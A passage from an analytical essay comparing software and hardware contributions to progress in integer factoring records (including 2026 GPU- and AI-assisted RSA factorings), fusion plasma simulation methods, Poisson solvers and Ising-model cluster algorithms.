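| RSA-260 | 260 | Sep 2026 | 16 | 13.5 GPU-years |
| RSA-896 | 270 | Sep 2026 | 41 | 30 GPU-years |

From 2009 to 2020, the record grew by 1.8 digits per year, about a third of Grace's rate. But RSA-240 took half as many core-years as RSA-768, though it should have taken more than twice as much work, so the slower growth doesn't mean that algorithms improved only a third as fast. Some of the reduction in core-years came from faster cores, and Boudot and colleagues thought a comparison across ten years of hardware would mean very little.

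Boudot and colleagues made a better comparison using discrete logarithms, a related problem that the number field sieve can also solve. Another team had set a 768-bit discrete logarithm record in 2016, and its search for successful candidates took about 4,000 core-years. Boudot and colleagues ran their own software on some of the same processors and estimated that the search for their larger, 795-bit record would have taken 3,100 core-years on those machines.

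The formula implies that the larger problem is about 2.25 times harder, so the old methods should have needed about 9,000 core-years. The new methods were therefore a 2.9-fold improvement on identical hardware, or 1.5 doublings in roughly three years. This rate of 0.5 doublings per year is at the low end of the usual range for hardware. The result is the closest factoring comparison to Grace's fixed-hardware SAT results, although it covers only one stage of a closely related problem and relies on the formula to adjust for size.

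Boudot and colleagues made these gains without a new basic method. They tested many combinations of settings on small samples to predict how much computation a full run would need. They also used ideas that specialists had known for years. One was testing many candidates at once for small prime factors, which nobody had used in a factoring record for general numbers. They suggest that such techniques may only be relevant for sufficiently large numbers.

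Boudot and colleagues' results also show that record dates are a poor measure of difficulty. Researchers factored a 768-bit number in 2009 but did not solve a 768-bit discrete logarithm until 2016, which made discrete logarithms look far harder. But on the same hardware, the 795-bit discrete logarithm took only 3.3 times as much work as factoring RSA-240.

### GPUs and AI in 2026

In September 2026 Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, factored RSA-260. Emmanuel Thomé, one of Boudot's coauthors, told Hall that factoring RSA-260 should take about three times as much computing as RSA-250. GPUs and AI agents helped, as kjfriedo reported in *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*. Just over two weeks later, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored RSA-896 with the company's AI model Claude, as Weis (2026) announced in *RSA-896*. Lu factored RSA-270 in November,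 but RSA-896 remains the record because it is one bit longer.

The website *Is RSA broken?* (2026) attributes the new records to "faster engineering, not a math break". The main step was adapting CADO-NFS, the open-source program that Boudot and colleagues had used, to run on GPUs. By the formula, RSA-896 would have taken about 18,000 core-years on the processors that factored RSA-250, but it took about 30 GPU-years, so each GPU did the work of about 600 cores.

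It is hard to say how much of this was software progress. The GPU version didn't help anyone still using the old processors, but people with GPUs needed it to use them well. Running the old and new programs on the same machine wouldn't answer the question, because the result would depend almost entirely on the machine chosen. Grace's subtraction method wouldn't answer it either, since the usual rate of hardware progress doesn't measure how much faster a GPU is at this particular task.

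In November 2026, AI agents from Google DeepMind, working with cryptographers, found a way to factor 1,024-bit keys with less work, according to Kovacs (2026) in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*. Keys of 2,048 bits, the current standard, remain secure. *Is RSA broken?* estimates that factoring one would take 35 billion times as much work as factoring RSA-896.

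Later that month Cogentic, another Google AI system, proved that an algorithm can factor any whole number with a running time that grows in the way the number field sieve formula describes. Faisal (2026) explains in *Google's Cogentic AI Posts Six Math Proofs in a Day* that this growth rate had previously rested on unproven assumptions, and that the best proven running time, from 1992, grew faster, in the way the quadratic sieve formula describes. The proof is a major theoretical advance but doesn't make factoring any faster in practice, as Charles Guillemet, the chief technology officer of the security company Ledger, points out in BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026).

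The rumors in that title concern a much bigger advance. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had heard that OpenAI or Anthropic might have found a way to factor in polynomial time, meaning the work would grow only as a fixed power of the number of digits. No lab had published such a method by November 28, according to America 2.0's *Has RSA encryption been broken?* (2026). The day before, Aaronson had written that the breakthrough he had specific information about would not imminently endanger any encryption now in use.

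## Physics simulation: a fusion chart and a claim about spin models

Grace had much less evidence for physics simulation than for SAT solving or factoring, only one chart about nuclear fusion and one quoted claim about models of magnets. Both come from the U.S. Department of Energy's *A Science-Based Case for Large-Scale Simulation Volume 2* (2004). She suspected that this report highlighted fast-improving methods. Its executive summary calls for "major, new, carefully balanced investments" in simulation. Keyes recalls in *Building a Science-Based Case for Large-Scale Simulation* that, to prepare the report, the department asked more than 300 scientists what they would do with 100 or 1,000 times as much computing power.

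Grace read the chart as showing that software and hardware had each contributed about half of the progress in fusion simulations. She noted that the chart came with little explanation and called the evidence on whether progress was jumpy "ambiguous".

### The fusion chart

The chart appeared a year earlier in Jardin (2003), *Plasma Science Contribution to the SCaLeS Report*, a chapter in which Stephen Jardin of the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory wrote up the workshop's session on plasmas. The 2004 report reuses the chapter's text almost word for word. A plasma is a gas so hot that its atoms have separated into electrons and nuclei. Fusion experiments use magnetic fields to confine plasmas at 100 million degrees, and simulations help predict when a plasma will become unstable or leak out.

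The caption attributes increases in "effective speed" to both faster hardware and improved algorithms. Jardin never defines the term, but it presumably means the raw speed an old method would need to match a new method's results. If a new method needs only a hundredth as many operations as the old one, a computer that performs a billion operations per second has an effective speed of 100 billion. According to Grace, the chart has a straight line for hardware and other lines that seem to show software gains in somewhat different applications.

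Keyes (2005), in *Scientific Discovery through Advanced Computing*, showed what appears to be the same chart, with notes on two of the methods it credits, both forms of implicit time-stepping.

### Implicit time steps

A simulation typically divides space into cells and time into steps. An explicit method works out each cell's next state from the current states of that cell and its neighbors. Each step takes little computation, but if the fastest wave can cross more than about one cell per step, small errors can grow until they ruin the result. The steps therefore have to be short enough for the fastest wave, even if researchers aren't interested in that wave.

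An implicit method instead looks for a next state that satisfies the equations at the end of the step. Since the new state of each cell depends on the new states of its neighbors, the computer has to solve a large system of equations at every step. But it can take much longer steps without the errors growing.

Suppose a quantity y shrinks at a rate of 1,000 × y per second, and the computer takes steps of 0.01 seconds. The explicit method subtracts ten times the current value at each step, so y goes from 1 to −9, then to 81, and so on. The implicit method sets the new value equal to the old value minus ten times the new value, so y goes from 1 to 1/11, then to 1/121. The true value after one step is about 0.00005. The implicit method understates how fast y falls but still ends up near zero, which is good enough for someone who wants to know what happens over the next minute.

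*Taking on the ITER Challenge, Scientists Look to Innovative Algorithms, Petascale Computers* (Sipics, 2006) reports Keyes's figures for ITER, an international fusion reactor in southern France. The fastest waves in its plasma are up to a million times faster than the events researchers want to study. If an implicit method takes 1,000 times as much work per step as an explicit one but needs only a millionth as many steps, it reduces the total work by a factor of 1,000.

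According to Keyes's notes on the chart, "partially implicit" methods filter out the fastest waves, but slower waves still limit the length of a step. "Semi-implicit" methods treat all the waves implicitly, so only the movement of heat and particles limits the step length. A program that switched from one method to the other could have suddenly become much faster. So progress in individual programs may well have been jumpy, even if the average was smooth.

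### Did the task stay the same?

Effective speed only measures software progress if the old and new methods do the same job. Implicit methods lose detail about fast waves, so they are only faster for questions that don't depend on that detail. The gain also depends on how much faster the waves are than the events of interest, so it varies between experiments. The gain from the number field sieve similarly varies with the size of the number being factored.

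According to Jardin, models had also become more complete as well as more efficient, which makes their effective speed harder to measure. Most turbulence simulations in 2003 treated the nuclei accurately but the electrons crudely, and simulating both properly would have taken 50 to 100 times as much computing. A program that added realistic electrons would take longer to simulate the same plasma but give better results. Someone calculating its effective speed could count this as a loss, a gain or no change, and Jardin does not explain how the chart handles such cases.

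Keyes gives more specific figures for three fusion programs that spent well over 90 percent of their computing time solving systems of equations. New solvers made this step 4 to 5 times faster in two of the programs, M3D and NIMROD. In the third, AORSA, a new formulation made production runs 27 times faster. These figures are better evidence of software progress than the chart because each compares a program before and after a specific change. But Keyes presented them as successes of a government initiative that had begun in 2001, so they are probably not typical.

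### Equal contributions at one grid size

Keyes's slides also contain a neat example of hardware and software contributing equally. Poisson's equation describes, among other things, the electric potential that a set of charges produces. To solve it on a computer, researchers divide a cube into n × n × n cells. The table shows how the work grows with n for four methods, and how much each method saves over the previous one when n is 64. (The savings ignore constant factors and use base-2 logarithms.)

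| Year | Method | Growth in work | Saving at n = 64 | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1947 | Gaussian elimination | n⁷ | – | – |
| 1950 | Successive over-relaxation | n⁴ log n | 44,000-fold | 15.4 |
| 1971 | Conjugate gradients | n³·⁵ log n | 8-fold | 3 |
| 1984 | Full multigrid | n³ | 48-fold | 5.6 |

Multigrid methods are fast because they also work on coarser versions of the grid. An error that stretches across the whole cube takes many rounds to correct if each round only adjusts neighboring cells. On a coarse grid, the same error covers just a few cells, so the computer can correct it with little computation and carry the correction back to the fine grid.

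When n is 64, going from n⁷ to n³ saves a factor of n⁴, which is 2²⁴, or about 17 million. Keyes counted about 36 years between the first method and the last, enough time for 24 hardware doublings at one every 18 months. So hardware and software each contributed a factor of 2²⁴.

The match depends on the choice of n. At n = 16 the software gain is 2¹⁶, so software contributed two-thirds as many doublings as hardware. At n = 256 the gain is 2³², a third more doublings than hardware. The first volume of the Energy Department's report, *A Science-Based Case for Large-Scale Simulation* (2003), acknowledges that the comparison is for n = 64 and that algorithms matter more for larger problems. The match also depends on hardware performance doubling every 18 months. If it doubled every two years, hardware would contribute only 18 doublings, and software would contribute a third more than that at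 n = 64.

The starting date matters even more. Software gained 15 of its 24 doublings in 1950, by which time hardware would have gained only two since 1947. Counting from 1950 to 1984 gives about 9 doublings from software and almost 23 from hardware. The rate at which the work grows with n can no longer be improved, because the solution consists of n³ numbers and no method can calculate all of them with work that grows more slowly than n³.

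### Larger claims for software

Keyes told Sipics that for any simulation field and any starting year, someone could probably argue that algorithms had outpaced Moore's law. His own Poisson example doesn't support this if you start in 1950 with a 64-cell grid.

In 2006 Keyes and Jardin forecast that ITER simulations could become 12 orders of magnitude faster over the next decade, with three orders from hardware and nine from software. Of the software gains, they expected four orders from adaptive grids, which use small cells only where the plasma changes sharply, and three from implicit methods. They expected one order from formulas that reach the same accuracy with fewer cells, and one from coordinates that follow the magnetic field.

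This was a forecast rather than a measurement, and it assumes the gains multiply. Jardin wrote in 2003 that researchers still needed to make adaptive grids work with implicit equations, and Keyes warned that the best solvers had much more trouble with the more accurate formulas. The forecast also took the most commonly used methods of 2006 as its baseline, so some of the expected gain would come from wider use of existing methods.

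Hanson quoted similar figures on his blog, Overcoming Bias. For the N-body problem, predicting the motion of many objects that attract one another, he gave a gain of 10⁷ from hardware and 10¹⁰ from software in 30 years. For sparse linear systems, where each equation involves only a few of the unknowns, he gave 10⁴ from hardware and 10⁶ from software in 25 years. On a logarithmic scale, software accounts for about 60 percent of the gain in both cases.

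The N-body gain also depends on the size of the problem. Calculating the force between every pair of N particles takes work proportional to N². The U.S. Department of Energy describes faster methods whose work grows as N × (log N)^1.5. Ignoring constant factors, these reduce the work about 30-fold for a thousand particles and 11,000-fold for a million. A reduction of ten orders of magnitude would require trillions of particles, so the reported gain must include other improvements or refer to an enormous simulation.

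### Landau's claim about spin models

The other evidence in Grace's physics section is a claim that the 2004 report attributes to the physicist David Landau. According to the claim, faster computers alone would have sped up simulations of spin models by three orders of magnitude between 1970 and 1995, while theory and better algorithms added another seven. The claim is in a list of advances that the 2004 report took from *Theory and modeling in nanoscience* (McCurdy, Stechel and colleagues, 2002), which also calls for new investment.

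Seven orders of magnitude from software are about 23 doublings, compared with 10 from hardware, so software accounts for 70 percent of the total. Grace's summary that physics simulations owe roughly half their improvement to hardware therefore fits the fusion chart but not the spin models.

The hardware figure looks low, though, because at the usual rate hardware would have improved by about four to five orders of magnitude in 25 years. If the total of ten orders is right, software's share would fall to between 50 and 62 percent. Users of the largest machines also gained from parallel processing. The U.S. Department of Energy notes that the speed of the winning program in a yearly supercomputing contest rose 35,000-fold between 1988 and 2003, compared with the thousandfold increase expected from Moore's law alone.

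### Cluster algorithms

The best-known spin model is the Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets, or spins, that each point up or down and tend to align with their neighbors. The traditional algorithm picks one spin at a time and calculates how flipping it would change the energy. It always flips the spin if the energy would fall, and sometimes does so if the energy would rise.

This works badly near the critical temperature, where the grid is close to becoming magnetized and large patches of aligned spins form. If the algorithm flips a spin inside a patch, its neighbors tend to flip it back. Patches change slowly, so the computer must pass through the grid many times before it gets a fresh sample. The number of passes grows roughly as L², where L is the width of the grid.

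In 1987 Robert Swendsen and Jian-Sheng Wang introduced a practical way to flip whole clusters of spins at once. A simpler version, which Wolff (1989) tested in *Comparison Between Cluster Monte Carlo Algorithms in the Ising Model*, starts from one random spin. It adds each aligned neighbor to the cluster with a fixed probability (about 36 percent at the critical temperature in three dimensions), then does the same for the neighbors of each added spin. When the cluster stops growing, the algorithm flips all of it. Wolff found that the slowdown near the critical temperature practically disappeared.

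But each cluster takes longer to process. In *Cluster vs Single-Spin Algorithms*, Ito and Kohring (1993) ran both kinds of algorithm on the same machines and compared the time needed for a given statistical accuracy, which is the kind of test Grace recommended. The table shows times on a Cray supercomputer for a two-dimensional grid. The single-spin times come from their fitted formula, and the cluster times are their measurements.

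| Width (L) | Single-spin updates | Cluster updates | Faster method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.09 seconds | 1.2 seconds | Single-spin, 13 times |
| 256 | 29 seconds | 15 seconds | Cluster, 2 times |
| 1,024 | 9,300 seconds | 390 seconds | Cluster, 24 times |
| 2,048 | 170,000 seconds | 1,700 seconds | Cluster, 98 times |

Doubling the width gives four times as many spins. The single-spin algorithm also needs about 4.5 times as many passes, so its work increases 18-fold. The cluster algorithm's work rises only about 4.4-fold between the last two rows, so its advantage roughly quadruples.

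The single-spin algorithm is faster on small grids partly because programmers had improved it too, by packing spins from many separate grids into each word of computer memory and updating them together. On the Cray, this code updated 720 million spins per second, while the cluster code updated about 1 million. The break-even point also depends on the hardware. In three dimensions, the cluster algorithm became faster at a grid width of about 80 on a workstation but about 200 on an experimental supercomputer.

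Ito and Kohring's results cast doubt on whether cluster algorithms could account for most of Landau's seven orders of magnitude. The most precise studies of the three-dimensional Ising model at the time used lattice widths of 8 to 128, where cluster algorithms had no clear advantage. One of these studies, which Landau cowrote in 1991, used single-spin updates.

The largest three-dimensional grid anyone had simulated was 3,072 spins wide. Extrapolating the Cray results to that size gives cluster updates a roughly 200-fold advantage. Even if better code had made single-spin updates 1,000 times faster since 1970, the combined gain would be about five orders of magnitude. The other two orders of magnitude would have to come from other methods or from a much larger grid.
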